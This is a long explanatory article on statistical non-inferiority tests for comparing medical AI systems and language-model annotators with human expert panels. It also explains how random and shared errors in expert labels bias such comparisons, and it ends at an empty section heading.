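1. Calculate κ for the human experts alone.
2. Replace one expert's labels with the AI's and calculate κ again. The change is Δκ, which is negative if agreement fell.
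3. Put that expert back, do the same for each of the others, and average the changes.
4. Repeat the calculation on many random resamples of the data (a method called bootstrapping) to see how much the average varies by chance.
5. Compare the low end of that range, its 5th percentile, with a margin.

In an invented example, three experts have a κ of 0.80 with each other, and the AI has a κ of 0.65 with each of them. When the AI replaces one expert, one pair stays at 0.80 and the other two have 0.65. The average falls from 0.80 to 0.70, so Δκ is −0.10. (Fleiss' kappa is close to this average when readers use each label about equally often.) With ten experts, only 9 of the 45 pairs would include the AI, and Δκ would be −0.03 for the same AI. A margin that is reasonable for three experts is therefore much too wide for ten.

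### Neonatal seizure detection

Seizures in newborns often have no visible signs, so doctors look for them on an EEG, but specialists who can read one are not always available. In *Validating an SVM-based neonatal seizure detection algorithm*, Tapani, Nevalainen and colleagues (2022) tested a detector that their Helsinki group had trained on recordings from 79 babies. The detector used a support vector machine, an older kind of machine learning. The test recordings came from 28 other babies, most of whom had had a stroke, and two experts independently marked the seizures.

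The two experts agreed with each other with a κ of 0.79, while the detector agreed with one expert at 0.59 and the other at 0.70. The team estimated the shortfalls at 0.197 and 0.085. Neither confidence interval included zero, so they concluded that the detector was inferior.

The team then added data from ten of these babies to the training set, retrained the detector and tested it on the other 18. The shortfall was 0.077 (interval −0.002 to 0.232), and the team called the detector non-inferior because the interval included zero. On the same 18 babies, the original detector had a shortfall of 0.084 (0.003 to 0.226) and was still inferior. Retraining had reduced the shortfall by only 0.007, which was enough to change the verdict even though the largest shortfall compatible with the data had risen slightly.

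This is the common mistake of treating "no significant difference" as non-inferiority. The retrained detector might have been as good as an expert, or its κ might have been 0.23 lower. It would have clearly failed a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.1, which PathAI used for its liver tool. Retraining raised the median sensitivity per baby from 52% to 65%, but 18 babies were too few to show that the remaining gap was small.

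Robert Hogan, John O'Toole and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2025 in *Scaling convolutional neural networks achieves expert level seizure detection in neonatal EEG*. Their dataset was much larger, with more than 50,000 hours of annotated EEG, counting each channel separately. According to Kljajic and colleagues, this was the only claim of expert-level EEG reading they reviewed that used the average change in κ. But they also say its original pass rule required the 95% interval for the change to include zero for at least one substitution, which doesn't quite match their first description. A rule that only requires an interval to include zero has the same flaw as Tapani and colleagues' criterion.

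### Which version separates experts from non-experts

Kljajic and colleagues replaced that rule with a margin based on the human experts. They resampled the data, calculated the experts' κ each time, and set the margin to the distance between the average κ and the 2.5th percentile. The AI passes if the 5th percentile of Δκ is above the negative of this margin. They compared the average version with three others, in which the AI has to meet the margin for every expert it replaces, for most of them, or for at least one.

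They also examined two other types of test. One compares the AI's agreement with the experts' majority label to the experts' agreement with each other, and the AI passes if the two confidence intervals overlap or the AI's is higher. This favours the AI because majority labels contain fewer random errors than one expert's labels. Suppose three experts are each right 80% of the time and err independently. Any two of them agree on 68% of cases. An AI that is right only 73% of the time would also match their majority on 68% of cases, so it would look as good as an expert.

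The other type is a pairwise test. Each expert in turn serves as the reference, and researchers score the AI and the remaining experts against that expert. The gaps between the experts' scores determine the margin. In the version the team tested, the widest gap set the margin for everyone, so one reader who often disagreed with the others could make the test very easy to pass.

Real recordings come without certain answers, so the team compared the tests on 116 simulated datasets with known answers. Each dataset had 30 readers, of whom between 1 and 29 were experts. The non-experts marked too many seizures, marked too few, or made errors in both directions. In half of the datasets seizures were as common as normal activity, and in the other half normal activity was 25 times as common. The team tested every reader against the other 29, as if that reader were an AI, to see whether each test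 passed the experts and failed the non-experts.

Each score below is the share of readers a test classified correctly, with more weight on datasets that had more experts. The ranges cover the four groups of datasets. AC1 is an alternative to κ designed for very unevenly distributed labels.

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Average change in κ | 0.964 to 0.993 |
| Average change in AC1 | 0.802 to 0.993 |
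| Most experts | 0.849 to 0.926 |
| Comparison with majority label, κ | 0.842 to 0.884 |
| Comparison with majority label, AC1 | 0.847 to 0.872 |
| Every expert | 0.731 to 0.817 |
| Pairwise | 0.658 to 0.690 |
| Any expert (the "any rater" test) | 0.658 to 0.662 |
| Passing everyone | 0.656 |

The "any rater" test was no better than passing everyone. The test that required matching every expert failed all the non-experts but also many experts. AC1 worked well when seizures were common but not when they were rare. Once normal activity was more than about ten times as common as seizures, AC1 stayed above 0.9 even for a reader who missed every seizure.

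The team then tested a support vector machine that the Helsinki group had published in 2019 and that an earlier study had reported as non-inferior by a different criterion. On the recordings of 79 babies, the 5th percentile of Δκ was −0.176, but it needed to be above −0.077. (Tapani and colleagues' shortfall was also 0.077, by coincidence.) The detector failed even the "any rater" test, although it passed the comparison with the majority label. Its AUC was high, at 0.908, but it found only 73% of seizure time.

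Two of the four authors, Hogan and O'Toole, work for CergenX, a company in this field, and the best-scoring test adapts one from their earlier paper. The detector that failed came from another group. The team chose it because it was the only one they could find with public code, and they did not report how Hogan's detector would do under the new rule. Bias is unlikely to explain the very large differences in the table, especially since the team has published its simulation code. But the team deliberately made the simulated non-experts inaccurate, so the results don't show how often an AI that is only slightly worse than experts would pass. The simulation also treated each moment of EEG separately, whereas a real detector might miss whole seizures of a particular kind.

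The study also shows how much data a consensus label can leave out. Requiring unanimity discards more data when experts disagree more or when there are more of them. With a majority vote, the average majority becomes weaker as experts are added, even if κ stays the same. In the Helsinki recordings, the three experts disagreed on 8.6% of the data. At least one expert saw a seizure in only 18.4% of the data, so requiring unanimity would discard almost half of the possible seizure time. In a second dataset, from Cork, it would discard a similar proportion of the possible seizure time, even though that is only about 1.2% of all the data. The team recommends always reporting the share discarded.

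If normal activity is 50 times as common as seizures, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity wrongly flags more than five times as much time as it correctly flags, yet its AUC stays at 0.9. The team therefore recommends reporting a measure that falls as false alarms accumulate, such as the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is high only if both kinds of error are rare. It also recommends comparing seizure burden, the minutes of seizure per hour, because a higher burden is associated with worse development later.

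### Measurements: the individual equivalence index

Kappa suits labels such as "seizure" and "no seizure". For a measurement such as the heart's ejection fraction, researchers can compare the sizes of the differences between readings. Obuchowski, who gave her name to the Obuchowski–Rockette method, and colleagues proposed an individual equivalence index for deciding whether a new imaging test is interchangeable with an existing one. Hu, Sahiner and colleagues, in *Statistical Testing of Overlap-Based Performance*, give its formula, which for an AI and human readers amounts to:

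index = average (AI − human)² − average (human − another human)²

Each comparison uses readings of the same patient. An index of zero means that replacing a human reading with the AI's adds no more disagreement than replacing it with another human's. Suppose three readers measure a patient's ejection fraction as 50%, 54% and 58%. Their squared differences are 16, 16 and 64, an average of 32. If the AI's reading is 55%, its squared differences from the three are 25, 1 and 9, an average of 11.7, so the index is 11.7 − 32 = −20.3. If its reading is 62%, the average is 74.7 and the index is +42.7.

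A negative index doesn't show that the AI is more accurate than the humans. The reading of 55% did well because it was near the middle of the three human readings, and such a value is usually closer to each reader's than the readers' values are to each other. If all three readers overestimated the ejection fraction, an AI that gave the correct value would get a worse index than one that gave their average.

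Tromp, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *A formal validation of a deep learning-based automated workflow*, used a scaled version of this index to test an AI on 602 heart ultrasound studies from 600 people. About 70% of the people had heart failure with a low ejection fraction and the rest had no heart failure. Three readers at a specialist laboratory had each measured 23 parameters, including heart volumes, wall thickness and blood velocities. The individual equivalence coefficient (IEC) was:

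IEC = (AI–human − human–human) / (½ × human–human)

Each term is an average squared difference. A difference between two humans includes both readers' errors, so half of the human–human term estimates one reader's error variance. The margin was 0.25, so the AI's error variance could be up to 25% greater than a human's, or its typical error about 12% greater. At that limit, the average squared AI–human difference would be 12.5% greater than the human–human one, not 25% as the paper's results section states.

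The AI passed the test for all 23 parameters. The average IEC ranged from −0.81 for the volume of the filled left ventricle to −0.04 for the thickness of its back wall, and the highest upper confidence limit was 0.20. The AI typically analysed a study in about a minute.

These figures leave out cases where the AI gave no measurement. The software withholds a measurement if the image fails its quality checks, so on average it measured 88% of the studies that all three humans had measured, and only 69% for one blood velocity. If the unmeasured images were the hardest, the comparison was easier than routine work. The humans also chose their own videos and heartbeats, so some of their disagreement came from measuring different beats. *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow* (Heo, Lee and Chang, 2026) lists the study as funded by Us2.ai, a company with which some of the study's authors were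 affiliated.

The margin is also relative to human error, which was large. For ejection fraction, the AI and human readings differed by only 1.2 points on average. But the limits of agreement, which normally cover about 95% of individual differences, extended 16.6 points on either side of that average. An AI can therefore be interchangeable with the experts on a measurement even when neither can make it precisely in a single patient.

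### Outlines of organs and lesions

The same approach works for outlines drawn on scans. Hu and colleagues at the FDA replaced the squared difference with a measure based on the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. It ranges from 0 for outlines that don't overlap to 1 for identical ones. If experts' outlines have an average Dice coefficient of 0.82 with each other and the AI's outlines average 0.79 with the experts', the AI's excess disagreement is (1 − 0.79) − (1 − 0.82), or 0.03.

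Hu and colleagues' test has no margin and checks only for a significant difference, so passing it doesn't establish non-inferiority. They warn against concluding from a pass that the AI and the experts are the same. Researchers could turn the test into a non-inferiority test by setting a margin for the excess disagreement.

In *Generalized Statistical Testing of Interchangeability in Performance*, the same team extended the method to the Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart two outlines are where they differ most. In simulations with 2 to 9 readers and 100 to 500 images, the test found a difference when none existed about 5% of the time, as intended. Real differences were easier to detect with more readers or images. Sometimes one measure revealed a difference that the other missed, because outlines can be wrong in different ways. The method treats the experts as fixed, so its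 results apply only to that panel.

In *Non-inferiority of Deep Learning Model to Segment Acute Stroke on Non-contrast CT* (Ostmeier, Heit and colleagues, 2022), three neuroradiologists outlined the damaged tissue on brain scans of 200 stroke patients. The team trained an AI on the outlines of one of them, expert A, and tested whether experts B and C agreed with the AI as well as they agreed with A. The non-inferiority margins were 2 ml for volume, 2 mm for distance and 0.05 for measures that range from 0 to 1.

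The AI was non-inferior on every measure except the Hausdorff distance. With both experts, the AI's median distance was less than 1 mm worse than A's, but the test could not rule out a loss of 2 mm. Some of the non-inferior results look surprising. On a measure of how closely the outlines' edges match, expert C's median agreement was 0.64 with A but 0.56 with the AI. However, the test used the median of the per-patient differences, which can be smaller than the difference between the two medians.

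The experts agreed poorly, with a median Dice coefficient of 0.46 between A and B and 0.38 between A and C. The task is hard because early stroke damage is barely visible on this kind of scan. An AI that agrees with one expert as well as another expert does could still outline the wrong tissue in many patients.

### Language models as annotators

Researchers increasingly use language models to label text, for instance by extracting facts from medical notes. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether a model can replace human annotators. The test needs at least three annotators and often only 50 to 100 items.

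Researchers leave out one annotator at a time. For each item, they compare how close the model and the left-out annotator are to the other annotators' labels. They calculate the share of items on which the model is at least as close as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator is at least as close as the model. The model beats that annotator if its share is significantly greater than the annotator's share minus a margin, ε. The model passes if, after correcting for multiple tests, it beats at least half of the annotators.

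Suppose there are 200 items. The model is closer on 24, the annotator is closer on 44, and they tie on 132. Counting ties for both, the model gets 156 out of 200 (78%) and the annotator gets 176 (88%). With a margin of 0.2, the model wins because its shortfall of 0.10 is smaller than the margin by about 2.5 standard errors (the standard error is about 0.04). With a margin of 0.1, it doesn't win, because the shortfall equals the margin.

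The margin depends on whom the model would replace. Calderon and colleagues used 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, reasoning that a larger loss is acceptable when the human labels cost more. In medicine, the model therefore gets the widest margin when it is compared with the most qualified people, even though their labels may be used for the most serious decisions. The margin also means that a model can "beat" an expert while being somewhat worse.

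In the study's medical example, six skilled annotators had scored 500 skin lesion images for features associated with melanoma. Of four models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six annotators and GPT-4o beat none. All the models passed on colour features, such as the number of colours, but struggled with shape features, such as asymmetry. A model could therefore pass overall while failing on a feature that matters for diagnosis.

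For categorical labels, the ideal model under this test always predicts the majority label. Calderon and colleagues prove that, on every item, such a model would be at least as close to the other annotators' labels as any annotator it is compared with. A model that was right when most annotators were wrong would lose the comparison on those items.

Other tests for language models use agreement across the whole panel. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) substitutes the model for each annotator and tests for equivalence, so a model that raised agreement too much would fail. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) object in *AltRA-Test* that such a model may be more reliable than a typical annotator. They propose a non-inferiority test that also works when different people have labelled different items, as is common in large datasets.

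Their method resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, replaces one at random with the model's and recalculates agreement. The margin for a panel of three is one tenth of the human disagreement:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

The margin allows agreement to fall by 0.02 if human agreement is 0.8, and by 0.07 if it is 0.3. For larger panels, the margin shrinks in proportion to the number of annotators, to correct for the smaller effect of replacing one person among many.

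Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. This rose to 95 when the team counted each model's best result from up to five prompting methods, but more attempts also give a model more chances to pass by luck. The test worked well on the only dataset that came with an independent answer, a set of small photographs. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

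The test becomes unreliable when people barely agree. In simulations, a model that gave random labels began to pass when human agreement was below 0.1, so the team recommends using the test only if agreement is at least 0.2. By contrast, the margin of the alternative annotator test does not grow with disagreement, and inconsistent annotators make that test harder to pass because it is less clear whether the model or the excluded annotator is closer to the others.

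### Margins based on human disagreement

Margins based on human variation are convenient because researchers don't have to say how much loss is acceptable. But the margin then depends on who was on the panel and, in some tests, on how many patients were in the study.

The accuracy an AI needs to pass the ultrasound test depends on who is on the panel. Suppose each of three readers measures ejection fraction with a typical error (standard deviation) of 4 points. With an IEC margin of 0.25, an AI with a typical error of up to about 4.5 points could pass, given enough patients. If a careless reader with a typical error of 10 points replaces one of the three, the limit rises to about 7.4 points, even though patients need the same accuracy as before.

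The margin in the average-κ test depends on the number of patients. It is the distance from the experts' average κ to the lower end of that average's confidence interval, so it shrinks as the study grows. The table shows an invented case in which an AI truly lowers agreement by 0.05. With 80 babies, the standard error is 0.04 for the experts' κ and 0.03 for Δκ, and both halve when the number of babies quadruples.

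| Babies | Margin | Chance that the AI passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.157 | 55% |
| 80 | 0.078 | 24% |
| 320 | 0.039 | 1% |

With a fixed margin of 0.05, this AI would have at most a 5% chance of passing, whatever the size of the study. Here its chance is highest in the smallest study, which reverses one of the main safeguards of non-inferiority testing. An AI exactly as good as the experts has about an 83% chance of passing in all three rows, so a larger study doesn't help it. In a very large study the margin shrinks almost to zero, and an AI that is trivially worse than the experts will fail.

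Omar and colleagues' margin avoids this problem because it depends on the level of human agreement, not on the uncertainty in measuring it. Researchers could fix the average-κ test by estimating human variation from an earlier, larger dataset and setting the margin before the study starts.

Neither change would give the margin a clinical meaning. Two detectors could each lower κ by 0.05, one by missing short seizures and the other by marking the end of each seizure too late. Only the first might leave a baby untreated. A clinically justified margin has to be in units that a doctor can judge.

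Tapani and colleagues reported results in such units alongside κ. They divided the recordings into periods and counted those with enough seizure activity to justify treatment under a common definition. According to the experts' consensus, 181 periods met this definition and 819 did not. Before retraining, the detector identified 151 of the 181 and wrongly flagged 103 of the 819. Its sensitivity was 83% and its specificity 87%, while the two experts, compared with each other, reached 89% and 97%. A neonatologist could judge whether missing 30 such periods is acceptable, or whether 103 false flags would lead to babies receiving drugs they don't need.

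## How errors in expert labels distort the result

The tests described so far use experts' labels as the standard, but experts disagree, so some of their labels must be wrong. Random errors, which are unrelated to the features of the case and differ between experts, make an AI and a human look more alike than they are. Systematic errors, which experts share because they follow the same rule or miss the same kind of case, favour whichever of the two makes the same mistakes.

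### Random errors shrink the difference

Suppose a panel labels each case as positive or negative and is wrong with probability e, independently of the reader's mistakes. A reader whose true accuracy is a will match the panel when both are right, which has probability a(1 − e). The reader will also match it when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)e, because there is only one wrong answer to give. The sum is:

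measured accuracy = e + a(1 − 2e)

The first e is the same for the AI and the human, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

measured difference = true difference × (1 − 2e)

If the panel is wrong on 15% of cases, the measured difference is 0.7 times the true one. A human who is right on 90% of cases scores 78% against the panel's labels, and an AI that is right on 83% scores 73.1%. The AI's true deficit of 7 points is measured as 4.9 points, which is inside a 5-point margin.

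This AI would need an enormous study to pass, because 4.9 points is so close to the 5-point margin. The errors have a larger effect on an AI whose true deficit is exactly 5 points, which should pass only 2.5% of the time. The panel's errors reduce its measured deficit to 3.5 points. If it and the human give different answers on 15% of cases, its chance of passing rises to about 23% with 1,000 cases and 69% with 4,000. A larger study makes this AI more likely to pass because it measures the reduced deficit more precisely. The errors in effect widen the margin from 5 points to 5 / 0.7, or 7.1.

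A study with this problem has lost some of its assay sensitivity. The loss is total when e is 0.5, because the panel is then guessing. Every reader scores 50%, and any AI can pass if there are enough cases. The European Medicines Agency's draft guideline warns that poor assay sensitivity makes false findings of non-inferiority more likely, but not false findings of superiority. In the formula, label error shrinks the difference between the AI and the experts, which can bring a bad AI inside the margin but can't turn its deficit into an advantage. Random error can therefore help the new method here, though researchers used to superiority trials may think of it only as a handicap.

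Blinding does not solve this. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* points out that an assessor who doesn't know which treatment each patient had can still favour the new treatment by reporting similar outcomes for everybody.

Random errors can also make it harder to pass. *The effects of outcome misclassification and measurement error* (Kim and Goldberg, 2001) found that their effect on equivalence trials depends on the type of outcome, the definition of equivalence, the error rates and the true difference. With a continuous outcome such as blood pressure, random measurement error leaves the average difference unchanged but widens the confidence interval, which makes passing harder. Errors in yes-or-no labels can also make a good AI less likely to pass. If an AI is truly 4 points better than the human, then in a study of 200 cases with the same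 15% disagreement and a 5-point margin, it would pass 91% of the time with perfect labels but 81% of the time with the panel's labels.

Adding experts reduces random errors. If three experts are each wrong on 15% of cases and err independently, their majority label is wrong on 6%, and the factor rises from 0.70 to 0.88. Adding experts won't remove a systematic error, because experts who follow the same mistaken rule vote the same way.

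### Sensitivity, specificity and rare diseases

A panel may be more likely to miss a disease than to see one that isn't there, or the reverse. For sensitivity, the important number is the share of the panel's positive cases that truly have the disease, written w here. The rest are healthy people whom the panel labelled wrongly, and a reader flags them only as often as it raises false alarms. If S is the reader's true sensitivity and C its true specificity:

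measured sensitivity = w × S + (1 − w) × (1 − C)

*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) gives an example with 1,000 cases, of which 100 have the disease. The reference standard is right on 90% of both the sick and the healthy, and the classifier under test is right on 80% of both. The reference standard labels 180 cases positive, but only 90 of those are sick, so w is 0.5. The classifier's measured sensitivity is therefore 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20, or 50%, although it finds 80% of the sick. Its measured specificity is 79%, close to the true 80%, because nearly all of the reference standard's negatives are healthy.

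A difference in sensitivity between two readers with equal specificity shrinks by the factor w. The table shows, with illustrative numbers, how a true deficit of 10 points would appear if the panel finds 90% of the people with the disease.

| People with the disease | Panel's specificity | w | Measured deficit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.90 | 9.0 |
| 10% | 99% | 0.91 | 9.1 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.50 | 5.0 |
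| 1% | 99% | 0.48 | 4.8 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.08 | 0.8 |

If 1% of people have the disease and the expert panel labels one in every 100 healthy people as sick, the AI's measured deficit in sensitivity is half the true one, so a true 10-point deficit falls within a 5-point margin. Missing sick people at random distorts measured sensitivity much less, because the sick people the panel identifies still represent those it misses.

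An AI's measured sensitivity can also rise because it raises more false alarms. In Foody's example, a second classifier with the same true sensitivity of 80% but a specificity of 70% would have a measured sensitivity of 55%. This is 5 points higher than the first classifier's, only because the second flags more of the healthy people whom the reference standard wrongly labels as diseased.

### Errors the AI shares with the panel

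So far the reader and the panel have made their mistakes independently. If they tend to be wrong on the same cases, the result can change direction. Let c be the share of cases on which both are wrong. Then:

measured accuracy = a − e + 2c

The formula has a factor of 2 because a reader and a panel that each make one mistake disagree on two cases if the mistakes fall on different cases, and on none if they fall on the same case. If the panel mislabels 15% of cases (e = 0.15), a perfect reader shares none of its errors and scores 85% against its labels. A model that copies those labels scores 100%, even though it is right on only 85% of cases.

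In a comparison, e cancels out:

measured difference = true difference + 2 × (errors the AI shares with the panel − errors the human shares with it)

Random errors shrink differences for the same reason, since a less accurate reader shares more of the panel's mistakes by chance. In the example of the AI with 83% accuracy and the human with 90%, chance alone would make the AI and the panel wrong together on about 2.6% of cases, and the human and the panel on 1.5%. If the AI and the panel are actually wrong together on 6% of cases, and the human's figure stays at 1.5%, the AI scores 80% and the human 78%. The AI then appears 2 points better than the human, although its true accuracy is 7 points lower.

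Conversely, errors in the panel's labels can make a system that is better than the panel fail. Suppose the panel is right on 85% of cases and a human is right on 90%, but they were trained in the same way and give the same wrong answer on 8% of cases. Scored against the panel's labels, the human gets 91% and a perfect AI gets 85%. The AI would fail a test with a 5-point margin because it is marked wrong wherever the panel is wrong, while the human gets credit for the errors they share with the panel.

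If the AI and the human share the panel's errors to the same extent, the extra credit cancels out. Unequal sharing distorts the comparison. This might happen if researchers compared an AI trained on similar experts' labels with a human from elsewhere. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, warn more generally that an imperfect reference standard can bias the comparison between two tests as well as the estimate for each one.

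The AI and the expert panel can also make the same errors because they look at the same image. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* discusses this problem for an inflammation at the tip of a tooth's root. If the experts base their labels on the same dental X-ray that the AI reads, neither can find disease that the X-ray doesn't show. The review accepts such labels when the AI's stated task is to find what is visible on the X-ray, but not when researchers describe agreement with the labels as detection of the disease.

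Difficult cases are another source of error. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of neural network to classify magnified photographs of skin lesions. The networks were all wrong on the same images far more often than chance would predict. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 of these images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. Their agreement (κ) with the dataset's labels was 0.61 on the easy images and 0.08 on the difficult ones, and their agreement with each other fell from 0.46 to 0.28.

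Blurred and poor-quality images explain part of this result. Some of the dataset's labels may also be wrong, since both the networks and the dermatologists disagreed with them. But if the same images are hard for people and software, an AI and a panel may not err independently, even if the AI had no access to the panel's labels.

### Contested and uncontested chest X-rays

On real data, researchers rarely know e, but they can see how far the panel agreed on each case. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model, which assumes that the share of experts who gave the majority label is also the probability that one more expert would give it. When five experts split three to two, another expert's expected accuracy is therefore 60%, only 10 points better than guessing. That expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching the majority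 on at least 80 of 100 such cases. If nine in ten experts agree on each case, another expert is almost certain to reach 80.

The team checked the model on 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public dataset from Stanford. Five radiologists had set the reference labels by majority vote, and three others, who had no vote, had read the same X-rays as comparators. The main measure was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flagged cases that are positive). Where all five reference radiologists agreed, the comparators' average F1 was 0.89 for findings that were not rare and 0.71 when rare findings were included. Where the five split three to two, the comparators' average F1 was 0.55 and their accuracy was 63%, close to the 60% that the coin-toss model predicts.

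The team also tested GPT-5.1 and three versions of Gemini. On the contested X-rays, the average gap in F1 between the radiologists and the models almost disappeared. The table gives the accuracy of one model, Gemini 3, on three findings. ("Support devices" are objects such as tubes and pacemakers.)

| Finding | Split among the five | X-rays | Radiologists | Gemini 3 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
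| Support devices | 5–0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 26 |
| | 4–1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 13 |
| | 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 5 |
| Enlarged heart | 5–0 | 162 | 98% | 91% | 7 |
| | 4–1 | 196 | 79% | 72% | 7 |
| | 3–2 | 142 | 66% | 63% | 3 |
| Lung opacity | 5–0 | 269 | 96% | 89% | 7 |
| | 4–1 | 125 | 83% | 82% | 1 |
| | 3–2 | 106 | 62% | 59% | 3 |

For support devices, the radiologists' F1 fell from 0.98 on the uncontested X-rays to 0.72 on the contested ones. The models' F1 stayed near 0.76, so they appeared to do better than the radiologists on the contested X-rays. The accuracy gap fell from 26 points to 5, which is about what the shrinkage formula predicts. If a three-to-two majority is right only 60% of the time, the label error rate e is 0.4 and a true gap of 26 points appears as 5.2. This doesn't prove that bad labels were the cause, because radiologists may also lose some of their real advantage on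 X-rays that are hard to read.

Elangovan and colleagues' most striking example is weaker than it looks. Gemini 3's F1 for detecting an enlarged heart was only 0.02 below the radiologists' across all the X-rays but 0.35 below on the uncontested ones. Only about six of the 162 uncontested X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so a few errors could produce most of that 0.35 gap. The gap in accuracy was 6 percentage points across all the X-rays and 7 on the uncontested ones, so including the contested X-rays barely changed it.

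Contested cases also distorted comparisons between models. Gemini 2.5 looked better than Gemini 3 where the radiologists had split three to two, and worse where they had all agreed. The team repeated the analysis on about 200,000 mammograms, but that dataset had no independent reader. They simulated one by drawing at random from the labels that had formed the reference standard, so the simulated reader always scored 100% where the doctors had all agreed.

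### Ambiguous photographs of skin

Experts can disagree because of careless labelling or because the available information is not enough to settle a case. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) studied both causes in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, using a dataset of skin photographs covering 419 conditions. Several dermatologists had ranked the conditions they thought possible for each patient. Earlier studies had combined these rankings into one label per case. Stutz and colleagues instead used a statistical model to draw 1,000 plausible sets of labels, and scored four AI classifiers against all of them.

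For at least a quarter of the cases, the most likely condition changed noticeably from one draw to another. The share of cases in which a classifier's top three suggestions included the most likely condition varied by up to 4 percentage points between the best and worst draws. Scoring against a single fixed label usually gave a higher result than averaging the scores over the draws. Grouping the conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty, but many cases still had evidence for more than one risk level.

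Scoring against a single label can hide a classifier's failure to list a serious condition. For one lesion, five of six dermatologists listed melanoma as a possibility and four listed haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. One classifier's top three conditions included haemangioma but not melanoma. Those three included the most likely condition in 70% of draws under one statistical model and 52% under another. A second classifier listed both conditions and scored almost 100% under either model. If haemangioma had been the only label, both classifiers would have been scored as fully correct, although the first had omitted a possible cancer.

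Two dermatologists who reviewed the least certain cases attributed most of the disagreement to missing information and inconclusive photographs, and only a little to mistakes. The review was informal, but if they were right, hiring more experts would not produce reliable labels for these cases. A variation of 4 points is nearly as large as a typical non-inferiority margin. The difference between an AI and a human might vary less, because a change in the labels can raise or lower both scores together. Stutz and colleagues compared classifiers only with each other, so we can't tell from their results how much less.

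### Correcting for a known error rate

If researchers know the label error rate e, and the errors are independent, they can undo the shrinkage by dividing the measured difference and its confidence interval by 1 − 2e. Suppose an AI scores 3 points below the experts, with an interval from −4.8 to −1.2. It passes a non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 points. If e is 0.15, the corrected interval runs from −6.9 to −1.7, and the AI fails.

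For sensitivity and specificity, researchers need the reference standard's own sensitivity and specificity. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives formulas for this. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, compared two older methods in simulations, one by Staquet and colleagues and one by Brenner. Staquet's method was more accurate when the errors were independent. It corrects sensitivity as follows:

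corrected sensitivity = (F × Cᵣ − B) / (R − N × (1 − Cᵣ))

N is the number of cases, F is the number the reader flags, B is the number of flagged cases that are negative by the reference standard, R is the number of all cases that are positive by the reference standard, and Cᵣ is the reference standard's specificity. In Foody's example, the classifier flags 260 of the 1,000 cases, and 170 of those 260 are negative by the reference standard. The result is (260 × 0.9 − 170) / (180 − 100), or 80%, which is the true sensitivity.

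Foody also gives a version in which the classifier is wrong wherever the reference standard is wrong. The classifier's measured sensitivity is then 94% and its measured accuracy 90%, although both are truly 80%. B falls to 90, and Staquet's formula gives a sensitivity of 180%. Researchers can see that this figure is impossible, but if the errors overlapped less, the formula would give a believable figure that was still too high.

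Umemneku Chikere and colleagues likewise found that both methods failed when errors were clearly dependent. Staquet's method could also give impossible values when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of people had the disease, which makes it unsuitable for many screening studies. The two methods can also give very different estimates. In a study of 261 patients who had a cell test for precancerous changes, with biopsy as an imperfect reference standard, the test's sensitivity was 65% before correction, 89% with Staquet's method and 50% with Brenner's.

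### Estimating the truth from agreement alone

The panel's accuracy is often unknown. Latent-class models estimate the true answer for each case, together with each reader's accuracy, from the pattern of agreement among the readers. The Dawid–Skene model of 1979 does this for several readers who label the same cases.

A simplified example shows how agreement rates can be used to estimate accuracy without knowing the true diagnoses. Experts A and B agree on 78% of cases, A and an AI on 74%, and B and the AI on 71%. If the three readers err independently and each is equally accurate on sick and healthy people, then for any pair, 2 × agreement − 1 = (2 × first reader's accuracy − 1) × (2 × second reader's accuracy − 1). The three pairs give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. The only solution in which all three readers do better than guessing is 90% for A, 85% for B and 80% for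 the AI.

Now suppose the two experts have the same accuracies as before but share some errors, so that they agree on 86% of cases. The same calculation gives estimated accuracies of 95% for A, 90% for B and 76% for the AI. It counts the experts' agreement on shared errors as evidence of skill, which raises their estimates and lowers the AI's. If the AI shared errors with one of the experts instead, the calculation would overestimate the accuracy of both the AI and that expert.

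Two readers' answers on a single group of patients are not enough to estimate the readers' accuracy. There are five unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and the prevalence), but the four possible combinations of answers supply only three independent numbers. The Hui–Walter method solves this by using two groups of patients with different prevalences. The second group adds one unknown, its prevalence, and three numbers, so there are six of each. The method assumes that each reader is equally accurate in both groups, which is doubtful if one group comes from a screening programme and the other from a specialist clinic. It also assumes that the two readers' errors are independent.

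Some latent-class models allow for shared errors, but this adds unknowns that may be impossible to estimate from the pattern of agreement. Menten and Lesaffre stress that the models also assume all the tests measure the same underlying disease. Pathologists who disagree about what counts as a ballooned liver cell would violate this assumption. The models can still help find problems. *STABLEVAL* (2026), a recent method of this type, estimates how strict or lenient each labeller is and which cases are ambiguous, so researchers can see where they need better labels.

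### Varying the assumptions and tightening the margin

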